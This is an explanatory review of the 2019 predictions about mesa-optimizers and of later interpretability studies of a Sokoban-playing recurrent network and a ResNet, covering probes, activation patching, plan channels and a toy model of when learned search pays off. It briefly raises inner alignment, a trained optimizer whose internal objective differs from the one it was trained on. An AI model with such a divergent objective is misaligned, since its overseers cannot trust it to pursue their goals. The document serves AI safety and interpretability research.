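# What makes neural networks learn to search: the 2019 predictions about mesa-optimizers and the later evidence

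## The 2019 predictions and how they can be tested

A mesa-optimizer is a trained machine-learning model that itself optimizes. When it runs, it searches among possible answers, moves or plans for one that scores well by some internal standard. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They argued that ordinary training could produce such models without anyone intending it, and they listed features of tasks and training methods that should make this more or less likely. Researchers have since looked inside networks that solve puzzles, play chess and write text, and some of their findings bear on these predictions.

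### Training as selection among algorithms

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Engineers choose the network's general structure (its architecture), a body of data or a simulated environment, and a number that measures success. A training procedure, nearly always some version of gradient descent, then sets the weights by changing them in many small steps, each in a direction that improves the number. Because different weights make the network compute different things, training is a search through a huge space of algorithms. With some weights the network may act like a table of memorized answers, with others it may act like a collection of rules of thumb, and with others it may work out each answer afresh.

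Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The elements can be outputs, plans, policies or strategies. Gradient descent fits this definition, and they call it the base optimizer when it trains a network. If the trained network also fits the definition, they call it a mesa-optimizer. They took "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", meaning one level below instead of one level above.

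Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on how it works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because nothing inside it compares ways of holding water; its designer did that. A planning program is an optimizer because it predicts the results of several plans and picks the one with the best predicted result. Most image classifiers are not optimizers, however much training has reduced their error.

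The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer depends on a network's internal structure rather than its behavior. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, host Daniel Filan objected to Hubinger that gradient descent selects mostly on behavior, so a behavioral definition should be easier to reason about. Hubinger replied that two networks can give identical outputs throughout training, one by searching and the other by applying a bag of heuristics, and then behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Which of the two emerges from training depends on inductive biases, the tendency of a training process to favor some equally successful networks over others, and these biases act on internal properties such as simplicity. Because the definition is structural, no test score can show that a network is a mesa-optimizer.

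The 2019 paper also discusses whether the objective inside such a network would match the base objective, the measure of success by which training selected the network. This problem, which the paper calls inner alignment, arises only if a mesa-optimizer exists, and the conditions under which one appears can be studied separately.

### The predicted conditions

Simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network that learns the game gains nothing from search. Search does help in chess and Go, where the best programs in 2019 relied on Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written algorithm that explores sequences of future moves, favoring those that have scored well. Most of the predictions rest on the idea that good performance requires some minimum amount of selection, which can happen in advance, while gradient descent tunes the network's rules, or at run time, while the network chooses an action.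 Each condition in the predictions makes one or the other more likely.

| Condition | Predicted effect on learned search | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse, branching tasks | Favors it | Search fits the action to each new situation, while fixed rules must serve all situations at once; a toy formula makes this pull grow with the number of situations. |
| Compression | Favors it | A short search procedure can replace a long list of specific rules. |
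| Task restriction | Works against it | A narrow task presents few new situations. |
| Human modeling | Favors it | People often optimize, so machinery that predicts them may also serve for optimizing. |
| Reachability | Depends on the path | Gradient descent moves by small improvements and may never arrive if a half-built search algorithm is useless. |
| Model capacity | Favors it | The more algorithms a network can represent, the likelier it is that one of them searches. |
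| Simplicity bias | Favors it | Training that prefers simple solutions prefers a compact general procedure. |
| Time penalties | Work against it | If computation at run time is costly, it pays to prepare heuristics during training. |
| Memory | Favors it | Stored intermediate results give a long computation time to finish. |
| Hard-coded optimization | Works against it | Built-in search leaves less for learned search to add. |

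The rows overlap. Compression and simplicity bias are nearly the same argument, applied first to the task and then to the training method. Memory helps partly through the factors in two other rows. Hubinger and colleagues expected it to increase capacity and to loosen the time limit on a network that must answer at the end of one forward pass, which is a single run from input to output through a fixed number of layers.

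Model size affects search in two opposing ways. A bigger network can represent more algorithms, which favors search. A smaller one has no room for a long list of special rules, so training has to find something compact that performs well, which also favors search. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues discuss these effects separately in the version they posted on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research. They call the breadth of available algorithms "algorithmic range" and cover limited capacity under simplicity bias. To predict whether larger models search more, one has to add to the 2019 argument a view about which effect is stronger.

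Hubinger and colleagues chose to offer theoretical considerations and no concrete examples, because they expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They thought that inducing it in a system of the time would require an artificial setup designed for the purpose. They warned that it would be hard to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimizer, since the tools for inspecting networks were weak and nobody had a general and precise definition of "optimizer". They conjectured that the smallest or shallowest circuit for a problem is never a mesa-optimizer, but presented this as speculative, and their conclusion describes the whole work as "still only speculative".

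Hubinger guessed in 2021 that most trained systems did not have this kind of structure. On AXRP he said that OpenAI Five, a set of agents that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2 at about a professional level, probably relied on many heuristics and not much search, even though the agents' behavior is plainly aimed at winning. When asked how often trained networks were mesa-optimizers, he said he had no idea, because finding out would require looking inside them.

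### Heuristics, plans and search

Heuristics, plan representations and learned search can look alike in a network's behavior, so they need separate definitions. A heuristic is a rule, fixed by training, that maps a situation to an action without comparing alternatives at run time. A plan representation is internal activity that encodes future actions. Learned search is a learned procedure that generates several candidate plans, evaluates them and selects one.

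Heuristics can be very good, and search can help produce them. The essay *Clarifying mesa-optimization* gives the example of a chess grandmaster with one second per move, who probably does no elaborate tree search and relies on intuitions shaped by years of play, including many hours of explicit calculation. Using these intuitions is not optimization, even though optimization produced them. The essay suggests that current neural networks work in roughly this way.

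A system can also have a plan, or something close to one, without doing any search. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski considers a guided missile that tracks its target with a simple model of the world and steers by explicit formulas, though he says he is unsure how real missiles work. If this description is right, the missile reasons about how to reach an objective without comparing possible courses of action, so it doesn't meet the 2019 definition. A conventional chess program does, because it considers a great many moves and evaluates each.

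*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* uses "search" to mean only a process that evaluates multiple candidates and returns the best one. A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, is a central example, and a thermostat is a central counter-example. On this usage, a process is more search-like the more candidates it considers, whereas the 2019 definition sounds like a yes-or-no matter. A network might fall in between, comparing two routes on hard puzzles and none on easy ones. Hubinger allowed for intermediate cases like this. People could not possibly run a large search before every movement, but they do sometimes compare strategies, and he called them a real, though not central, example of mesa-optimization.

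### Probes and activation patching

To tell these cases apart, researchers have to work with a network's activations, the numbers its layers produce while processing an input. They mainly use two techniques, and one small example can explain both.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes across a walled grid onto target squares but cannot pull them. Suppose a board has one box in the middle of a corridor and a target at the left end. When a trained network is about to play, does it already represent, several moves ahead, that the box will go left?

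A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a feature out of activations. Probes became popular in language research, where they read out linguistic properties, as Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) applied them to Sokoban. They had an agent play thousands of games, then labeled every square according to whether the next box to leave it goes up, down, left or right, or no box leaves it again. Their smallest probe computes a score for each of these five labels from a square's 32 activations, using only 160 weights. If the probe predicts "left" for a box's square long before the agent pushes the box left, the activations carry information about a future action.

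That result can mislead, because the future push depends on the board, which is the network's input, so a powerful enough probe could solve the puzzle by itself. Bush and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on the raw board as a baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings, describes another safeguard, which is to give the probe randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. The survey also reports a finding that a sufficiently complex mapping can fit any network, even one with random weights, to any causal explanation a researcher proposes. This is why researchers prefer small probes. Even if a probe reads the information from the activations instead of computing it, the network may not use that information, since activations can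 hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because the network may represent it in a form the probe cannot capture.

Activation patching can test whether the network uses the plan. The researcher replaces some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observes how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In the example, the second board would be identical to the first except that its target is at the right end of the corridor. The researcher would save the activations for the box's square during a run on the first board, then insert them at the same square during a run on the second. If the agent now pushes the box left, away from the target, those activations help determine its action. If it still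 goes right, the plan may be stored elsewhere, or the network may hold more than one copy of it. Bush and colleagues used a similar technique. They added the probe's direction for a label to the activations of chosen squares to make the agent take a longer route than it otherwise would.

Patching also has weaknesses. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of metric and the method of corrupting the input can change the interpretation of the results, and offers tentative evidence that some corruptions push a model into abnormal states. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers rarely find a small set of components that is both necessary and sufficient for a behavior, and the sets they do find typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance in behavior.

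### A ladder of evidence

Authors use the word "planning" for findings of very different strength. It helps to arrange them in order, from the weakest evidence for learned search to the strongest:

1. The network performs better when it gets extra computation at run time.
2. A probe decodes a plan from its activations.
3. The plan is causal: changing it changes the actions.
4. The network generates alternatives and compares them.
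5. The network explicitly represents the objective by which it compares them.

Only the last two together meet the 2019 definition.

If a network performs better with extra computation, it is not relying on the crudest heuristics, such as a lookup table, which gives the same answer however long it runs. It could still be using a subtler heuristic. Suppose a network passes information about walls and targets from each square to its neighbors, one square per step. Extra steps would let the information travel further and improve play, even though the network never compares two plans. Bush and colleagues note that mechanisms other than planning could produce planning-like behavior. The test is also unavailable for many networks, because there is no simple way to add computation to a single forward pass through a fixed stack of layers, but this is not evidence that those networks do not search.

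Finding a plan that can be decoded from a network and that affects its behavior is a much stronger result, and much of the best experimental work stops there. But such a plan can exist without search, as Demski's missile example shows. A network that computed a single route by formula, stored it and followed it would pass the tests for a plan and for causation without ever computing an alternative.

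To show that a network compares plans, researchers would want to find two candidate routes for the same box and an evaluation of each, then reverse the network's choice by altering an evaluation. Bush and colleagues report suggestive cases in which the decoded plan first follows a route that looks promising and then switches to another, but they describe this evidence as qualitative. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later study of a Sokoban-playing network, also describes their inference about the search algorithm as qualitative. One problem is that the network may have abandoned the first route after comparing two plans, or it may have had one plan throughout and repaired it where it ran into a wall.

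Their definition of planning is looser than the 2019 definition of optimizing. It requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. It does not require an explicit objective anywhere in the network, so an agent can plan in this sense without being a mesa-optimizer.

The requirement that the objective be explicit is the hardest to meet and also the least clear. Filan tested it on AXRP with a maze-solving program that has misleading variable names. One variable, named as the utility, holds the length of the path, and another, named as the maximizer, minimizes it, so the program finds the shortest path although the names suggest the longest. Hubinger answered that the objective is what the program actually pursues, which is the negative of what the name suggests, and that someone who could read the names but not the implementation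 would be badly misled. Similarly, if a probe finds a feature that tracks how good a position is, that feature does not count as the objective until experiments show that the network ranks options by it.

A harder case would be a network in which candidate routes spread across the board from a box, and the first to touch a target suppresses the rest. It would select short routes from among several, but none of its activations would represent length. The 2019 text gives no rule for deciding whether this objective is "explicitly represented", and whether the network counts as a mesa-optimizer would depend on that.

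### What a clean test needs

The ladder applies to one network at a time, but the predictions compare networks. More diversity should lead to more search, and a time penalty should lead to less. To test one of these predictions, a researcher has to vary a single condition, hold the rest fixed, and examine every resulting network by the same standard. For diversity, one could train copies of a network on a hundred game levels and on a hundred thousand, with the same architecture and number of training steps, and then look for a causal plan in each. Each setting would need several random starting points, because two runs with the same setup can produce different networks. The researcher would also need to control for skill, since a network that plays badly may lack a plan only because it has learned very little. In that case, the comparison would not show what kind of algorithm training tends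 to produce.

Few studies have this form. Most examine what one capable network does, which can show that it learned to plan but not what caused it to. Bush and colleagues list the role of training factors, such as architecture and environment, as a question for future work.

Some conditions are hard to isolate even in principle. Giving a network memory usually also gives it more computing time and capacity. A test of memory should therefore compare a recurrent network, which carries its activations from one step to the next, with a network that has no memory but has a similar number of parameters and sequential steps.

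With large language models, which learn to predict text, the difficulty is mostly economic. The computation in a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, since each piece of text has to pass through the whole network. A developer whose budget grows fourfold could use it all to add parameters, but the network would then see too little text to make good use of its size. If the developer only added text, the small network would soon stop improving. It therefore makes sense to increase both, so size, data and training compute rise together from one generation to the next.

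Model size, amount of text and length of training each affect a different row of the table. A larger network can represent a wider range of algorithms and is under less pressure to compress. More text usually means more varied text, and longer training gives gradient descent more steps in which to reach a complicated algorithm. If the larger of two commercial models plans ahead and the smaller does not, any of these could be the reason. Separating them requires training networks that nobody would train for practical use, such as a large one on little text or a small one on a great deal.

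## Memory and repeated computation: the Sokoban agent that learned to plan

Hubinger and colleagues listed memory as one of the conditions that favor learned optimization, because search takes time. If a computation is too long for one forward pass, a network that can store its activations and continue from them at the next move can spread it over several passes.

Researchers have learned the most about this idea from an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) described the agent in January 2019, five months before the predictions appeared. Its network has memory and runs its layers several times before each move. Guez and colleagues studied only the agent's behavior. From 2024 on, other researchers retrained the network and looked inside it, and their results provide stronger evidence than the original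 experiments could.

### The network

Each Sokoban board in these experiments is a ten-by-ten grid. The outer ring is wall, leaving an eight-by-eight playable area with four boxes and four targets. The player can only push boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable many moves before the mistake becomes apparent. The agent gets points for placing boxes on targets and a larger reward for finishing the level. It loses a point for pushing a box off a target and gets a small penalty for every step.

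Guez and colleagues trained the agent by model-free reinforcement learning. The agent plays, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to make actions that led to more reward than expected more likely. The network receives neither the rules of the game nor a procedure for trying out moves in advance. Other groups had built networks whose structure copied a planning algorithm, and Guez and colleagues wanted to know whether a network without such structure could learn to plan.

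They called their design the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its building block, the ConvLSTM, combines a convolutional layer with an LSTM. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every square of the board, mixing each square's activations with those of its neighbors. An LSTM is a recurrent layer with gates that control how much of its stored state it keeps and how much it overwrites. A ConvLSTM's memory is a grid, so each square of the board has its own stored numbers, 32 for each part of a layer's state.

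A DRC(D,N) network stacks D of these layers and runs the whole stack N times per move. Write $f$ for one run of the stack, $i_t$ for the encoded picture of the board at move $t$, and $s_{t-1}$ for the memory left over from the previous move. With N = 3, the new memory is

$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t).$$

DRC(3,3), the version that most later work examines, therefore performs nine layers of sequential computation per move. The three runs share the same weights, so the repetition adds computing time but no parameters. Since $s_{t-1}$ feeds into $s_t$, the computation also continues from move to move, and after five moves the network has had 45 sequential layers of computation to work on the level. This is the kind of extra time that the 2019 argument describes.

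The network needs time partly because information spreads slowly across the board. The layers use filters three squares wide, so a signal normally moves one square per layer, and a route that winds around walls can easily be longer than nine squares. Guez and colleagues added a shortcut that averages each layer's activations over the whole board and feeds the result back to every square, but found that such extras improved performance only slightly.

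### What the architecture comparison shows

Guez and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the same task and measured the share of unseen levels that each one solved.

| Network | Memory between moves | Activations laid out like the board | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Yes | Yes | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | No | Yes | 14% | 96% |
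| Plain convolutional network | No | Yes | 25% | 92% |
| Flat LSTM | Yes | No | 5% | 74% |

A ResNet is a deep convolutional network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. It has no memory between moves. Like DRC(3,3), the flat LSTM has memory and three layers that it runs three times per move, but it stores its state as an unstructured list of numbers. Planners with built-in structure ended between 56% and 84%.

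The flat LSTM finished far behind two networks without memory, so memory was clearly not enough by itself. Good play didn't require it either, since the ResNet, which had no memory, solved 96% of the levels. The DRC's advantage was largest early in training and small by the end, although the ResNet still failed four times as often as the DRC. A memory laid out like the board seems to suit a game with local rules, and combining the two led to much faster learning than either memory or a board-like layout alone.

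The team also varied D and N while holding their product at nine. DRC(1,9), one layer repeated nine times, did worse than DRC(3,3). DRC(9,1), nine different layers run once, learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but ended at a similar level on the ordinary puzzles. When both were trained on a harder set, DRC(9,1) overtook DRC(3,3), reaching 94% against 91.5% after a billion steps. So a taller stack of layers provides sequential computation about as well as repeating layers within a move.

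None of these comparisons cleanly isolates memory, because the ResNet and the DRC also differ in size, depth and type of layer. The closest thing to a proper control is a network the team trained to make its harder levels. It was a DRC(1,1), a single layer run once per move, with its memory wiped at every step. It solved about 95% of the easy levels, and the team collected the levels it failed in ten attempts into a set called "medium".

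Most of the easy levels evidently need little planning, because a one-layer network without memory can solve them. The team chose medium levels that one memoryless network had failed to solve, so if networks with memory do better there than networks without it, this selection may account for some of the gap.

### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues took a behaviorist approach. They tested whether the agent generalizes to new situations, learns from little data and makes good use of extra thinking time, and they counted these abilities as signs of planning whatever the mechanism. When agents trained with four boxes were tested with seven, the performance of DRC(3,3) fell by only 3.5%, while that of the smaller DRC(1,1) fell by 18.5%. The team also varied the number of training levels, which is relevant to the prediction about diverse tasks.

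To get extra thinking time, the agents had to take up to ten "no-op" steps at the start of a level. These steps leave the board unchanged while the recurrent layers keep running. With them, the DRC networks solved about 5% more of the medium levels, while the flat LSTM did not improve. This result belongs on the lowest step of the ladder.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) later studied what the extra steps do in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They trained their own DRC(3,3), with 1.29 million parameters, for two billion steps. Six forced steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, and beyond 16 steps the benefit shrank slightly. In the levels that the network solved only with the six extra steps, the agent without them pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early and so blocked the others. With the extra steps, it delayed that push. The agent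 also sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it the same kind of extra time but incurs the step penalty.

### A plan laid out on the board

To find out whether the network was refining a plan during those steps, Bush and colleagues read its activations. They used the small probes described above to read the boxes' routes, and trained a second set to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square. Both sets predicted far better than probes trained on the raw board. Giving a probe the activations for the eight surrounding squares as well barely helped, so the network stores the plan for a square at that square.

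They also tested whether the network stored its plan as a list of actions, such as left, left, up, right. Probes for the action three steps ahead, four steps ahead and so on did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, even though they had 64 times as many parameters as the square-by-square probes. The plan consists of directions attached to squares of the board, with little information about the order of the moves.

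When Bush and colleagues forced the agent to wait for five steps, the plan they decoded matched its eventual behavior increasingly well over the 15 runs of the stack. To test whether the plan controls behavior, they built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to reach the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box to reach a target. They then added the probe's directions to the activations to favor the long route. The agent took the long route to the boxes in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. For the box routes, the intervention worked in 56% of cases in the first layer and 81% in the third, where random directions of the same size worked in 4%.

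Taufeeque and colleagues tested the plan on difficult standard levels instead of small handmade ones. Their box-direction probe, which reads 192 activations per square, reached an F1 score of 86.4. F1 combines the share of a probe's predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and 100 is perfect. The probe predicted over 90% of box moves correctly 50 steps before they happened. A typical training level takes 30 steps to solve, so the plan often extends to the end of the level.

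Their interventions changed the activations only as much as needed. If a probe scores activations $h$ by the product $h \cdot p$, they made the smallest change to $h$ that raised this score to a chosen value, and they set the scores of the competing directions to zero. They used this method to try to make a box go in a direction other than the planned one, and it worked in 49.3% of cases on average. Many failures involved pushes that would have trapped the box, which the network did not make. They therefore also computed a best-case figure, which counts a situation as a success if any of the three alternative directions works without an obvious trap. This figure was 82.5%. It is higher partly because it allows three tries, while the average counts it as a failure when the network avoids trapping the box. How far these activations control the box probably lies between the two figures.

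Their probe for the agent's own direction shows why decoding is weaker evidence than control. It scored a respectable 72.3, but interventions with it succeeded only 7.1% of the time on average and 20.7% in the best case. Bush and colleagues obtained 90% to 99% for the agent's route, and the difference is mostly due to the levels. In the handmade ones, the agent only has to choose a way across empty floor. On ordinary levels it is often pushing a box, and then the agent's direction depends on the plan for the box.

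Both studies show that the agent has a plan that can be read from the network and that affects its actions, which is the third step of the ladder. When Taufeeque and colleagues steered the agent onto a poor plan and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and switched to that, which suggests that the network doesn't just compute a route once and then follow it.

### How the route grows

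In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, researchers at FAR.AI, the Berkeley organization where most of the 2024 team worked, later explained how the network constructs these plans. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each of three layers, and each channel holds one number per square. Instead of using probes, the researchers inspected the channels one at a time, and they found that 59 carry pieces of the route. If a "push right" channel is active at a square, a box that arrives there will go right.

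To confirm this, they erased the stored values of these channels at each step, so that the network had to recompute them from the current board. The solve rate on medium levels fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels lowered it by 41.3%. The network carries its plan from move to move in these channels and plays much worse when it has to start over. The experiment doesn't show that a network trained without memory would fail to plan, because this one had learned to rely on its storage.

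Each channel has a plain meaning, so the researchers could work out the algorithm from the weights that connect the channels. For example, a box might sit in an open area with a target some squares below it and to the right.

1. On the first run, weights that respond to boxes and targets activate the route channels on a few squares around each of them.
2. Other weights extend these fragments. An active "down" at one square activates "down" at the next square below, and a mirror-image set of weights works backward from the target. A fragment can also turn, but the weights for turning are smaller, so a route runs straight until something stops it.
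3. Walls contribute negative values. The weights that extend a route also pass these negative values back along it, which erases a dead end square by square and lets another branch grow.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each one's activation suppresses the other's. The stronger survives, and the network acts on it.

Searching from both ends is a known technique that can save a lot of work. Bush and colleagues had suspected that the agent did this from watching the decoded arrows, and later researchers found a mechanism for it. They tested the third step by forcing the negative values at obstacles to be positive. In one large level, the route then ran straight through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change prevented the erasure in 85.1% of cases in the channels that hold distant moves. The figure was 48.9% in the channels for the next ten or so steps, where negative values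 also serve other purposes.

The agent also uses memory to separate near moves from distant ones. Sometimes one box has to pass through a square going right and a second box has to pass through it later going down. The short-term channel holds "right" while the long-term channel holds "down". After the first push, "down" moves into the short-term channel. Only the short-term channels suppress one another, so the plan for the second box survives until the agent needs it.

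The mechanism also explains why the network failed on very long routes. Taufeeque and colleagues had replaced its final layers, which accept only one board size, with a small read-out so that they could run it on larger boards. The network solved long zig-zag corridors on boards up to 15 squares wide but none on wider ones, however much time they gave it. The later work shows that the activations fade as a route lengthens. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zags up to 25 squares wide.

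The same structure appeared in four more networks that the researchers trained from different random starting points, although the mutual suppression was clear only in most of them. In the main network, the structure emerged after about 19 million of two billion training steps. Bush and colleagues examined their own agent every million steps up to 50 million, and found that the number of extra levels it solved with thinking time rose together with the accuracy of the plan probes. This is a correlation, and the agent was improving in many ways at once, but the timing in the two studies agrees.

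Taufeeque and colleagues found that the benefit of extra thinking steps grew quickly during the first 70 million steps of training and then, on medium levels, slowly declined. They speculate that the network was acquiring better heuristics. If they are right, fixed rules later replaced some of the computation that the network had first done at run time, which is the trade that the 2019 predictions describe.

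### Whether the network searches

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the DRC probably does not search, because they failed to find several expected signs of search. The decoded plan changed from one route to another, but they never saw two complete plans at once. They trained probes to find a predicted value for each plan, but found none. A probe on the whole board did recover the network's estimate of its future reward almost perfectly, but the network could produce this estimate by counting the squares on the planned route. The number of thinking steps a level needed also had little relation to the number of positions the A* search algorithm examined.

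The mechanism found in 2025 overturns part of this conclusion. The researchers built a level in which a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes are present in the activations from the first run. They start at similar strength, but the slightly stronger one grows and the other disappears within a couple of moves. When the researchers cut the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. In this level, then, the network holds two candidate plans for the same box at the same time and selects one. The earlier search for plan values missed this because the network compares the plans by activation strength, not by predicted reward.

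In another experiment, the network had two routes to a target, one 13 squares long and one 7, and its starting memory was set so that each route lacked only its last two squares. The network took the longer route, which reached the target with the higher activation. When the long route instead lacked three squares and the short one two, the network took the short one. The strength therefore measures which route connects first, and the network prefers that route. In ordinary play this is usually the shortest route, because routes grow one square at a time.

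This comes close to the test proposed above for the fourth step of the ladder, which was to reverse a choice between two candidate plans. The clearest demonstrations use levels built for the purpose, though, so they show that the network can weigh alternatives but not how often it does. The network also compares directions square by square, and there is little evidence that it ever evaluates a plan for the whole board. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target. An agent that evaluated complete plans should notice that only one box fits.

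*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* goes beyond claiming that the network searches and presents it as a real example of a mesa-optimizer, which would put it on the top step. It argues that the route activations work like a learned value function, in which targets feed in positive values, obstacles feed in negative ones, and the larger value wins. The paper's own experiment with the two routes raises an obvious objection. Training penalized every step, yet nothing in the activations records how long a route is, and the preference for short routes is a side effect of how fast the weights extend them. The previous section described a hypothetical network whose routes spread from a box until the first to touch a target suppressed the rest, and this trained network is very nearly that case.

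The activations represent whether a route leads from the box to the target without hitting a wall, but not how good one working route is compared with another. If "a route that works" counts as an objective, the network can be called a mesa-optimizer with a simple goal. On the stricter view that the network must rank working routes by a quantity it represents, the ranking lies in the weights and the definition is not met. On either view, the evidence for learned search is stronger than a decoded plan alone would provide, and the network was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

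The researchers cannot explain how the agent decides to switch between boxes when that saves steps. They also report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

### The same game without memory

One way to test whether any of this requires memory is to look at networks without it. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet with 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as the DRC, on the same levels. After two billion steps, the ResNet solved 97.9% of the ordinary test levels and 59.4% of the medium levels, while the DRC solved 99.3% and 76.6%.

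The ResNet also represents a plan. A probe for box directions reached an F1 score of 84.5 and could predict moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. The network recomputes the whole plan from scratch in one forward pass at every move, so the plan does not improve as the level goes on. Taufeeque and colleagues found that probes on single layers improved through the first four layers, so the ResNet seems to do in successive layers what the DRC does in successive runs. Because the ResNet cannot carry anything over between moves, it has no counterpart to the DRC's gain from thinking steps or its walking in circles.

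The ResNet's score of 84.5 is not comparable to the DRC's 86.4. The ResNet's probe reads 1,024 activations instead of 192, which makes it more able to compute the answer itself, and the researchers tested the ResNet on medium levels instead of hard ones. They describe the ResNet's plan as causal, but they report only probe scores for it, with no intervention.

Bush and colleagues ran the missing intervention on a different ResNet with 24 blocks. Adding the probe's directions to the network's activations steered both the agent and the boxes onto the longer routes. This worked very well at the first layer after they multiplied the directions by four. They call these results preliminary. The probes' accuracy rose until about the tenth layer for the boxes and about the sixteenth for the agent's path, so the network may compute the boxes' routes before the agent's.

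A network without memory can learn a plan that guides its actions, so the strong form of the prediction, that planning of this kind needs memory, is false for Sokoban. The weaker form, that memory makes such planning more likely or better, has some support. DRC(1,1), the smallest DRC, runs a single recurrent layer once per move, which is far too little computation to lay out a long route within one move. Taufeeque and colleagues still found a plan in it, with a probe score of 72.3. The plan was reliable for near moves and poor for distant ones, and it improved when they gave the network extra steps. Memory let this very shallow network build up over several moves something that the ResNet builds in one pass through many layers.

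It is unknown how far this supports the prediction about search, as opposed to planning. The evidence that competing routes suppress each other comes from DRC networks, and the researchers warn that a ResNet or another architecture may have learned a different algorithm. Bush and colleagues saw their ResNet assign two boxes to the same target in an early layer and send one of them elsewhere in a later layer, but a network could do that by repairing a single plan. The most direct test would compare the ordinary DRC(1,1) with the version whose memory Guez and colleagues wiped at every step, probing both for plans and then for competing plans. The two have the same layers and number of weights, so memory would be almost the only difference between them.

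## Diverse environments and procedurally generated games

Guez and colleagues trained their Sokoban agent on 900,000 different levels. Hubinger and colleagues thought that such variety favors learned search, because search can adapt to each new situation instead of relying on one set of fixed rules for all of them. They expressed this argument as a small formula, which makes it easier to see what they assumed and what an experiment would have to vary to test it.

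### The toy model

The formula measures optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to cut a set of options in half. A process that picks one policy out of 1,024 has halved the set ten times, so it has applied 10 bits. Hubinger and colleagues assume that reaching a given standard of performance always takes some minimum number of bits, which can come from training or from the network's own search. The model has four quantities:

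- $N$ is the number of instances of the task, such as game levels. Each instance needs a completely different policy.
- $P$ is the total optimization power of the base optimizer, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- $x$ is the optimization power that the trained network applies by itself whenever it meets an instance.
- $f(x)$ is the part of $P$ that the base optimizer has to spend to produce a network capable of $x$.

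The rest of the budget, $P - f(x)$, goes into tuning the network's heuristics. Since no two instances share a policy, tuning for one does nothing for the others, and each instance gets only $(P - f(x))/N$. The network's own search is not diluted in this way, because the network works on only one instance at a time. Each instance therefore gets the full $x$. If training makes the total per instance as large as possible, it selects

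$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x, \qquad P - f(x) \ge 0,$$

where "arg max" means the value of $x$ that makes the expression largest.

Raising $x$ by one small unit adds one unit of search to every instance and removes $f'(x)/N$ units of tuning from each, where $f'(x)$ is the total tuning given up for the next unit of search. If each further unit of search takes more tuning than the last, $x$ is best where the gain equals the loss, so $f'(x^*) = N$.

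Suppose $f(x) = x^2$ and $P = 10{,}000$. Then $f'(x) = 2x$, so $x^* = N/2$, and the budget limits $x$ to 100.

| Instances $N$ | Search $x^*$ | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With 10 instances, search adds almost nothing to the total. With 100 instances, it raises the total by a quarter. From 200 instances onward, the whole budget goes into building the searcher, and the total stays at 100 as the number of instances grows, while a network that uses only heuristics keeps getting worse.

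The budget $P$ does not appear in the condition $f'(x^*) = N$. If training lasts twice as long, the 100-instance case still has $x^* = 50$, and all the extra power goes into heuristics, raising the total from 125 to 225. In this model, more training increases search only when the original budget was too small to reach $x^*$.

With a linear cost, $f(x) = cx$, the total becomes

$$\frac{P}{N} + x\left(1 - \frac{c}{N}\right).$$

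If $N$ is smaller than $c$, each unit of search lowers the total, so the best choice is no search. If $N$ is larger than $c$, each unit raises the total, so the best choice is to use the whole budget for search. For example, let $c$ be 100 and $P$ be 10,000. At $N = 99$ the network uses only heuristics and gets a total of about 101, and at $N = 101$ it only searches and gets 100. Performance barely changes when the network switches from heuristics to search, so a researcher who looked only at scores would miss the switch.

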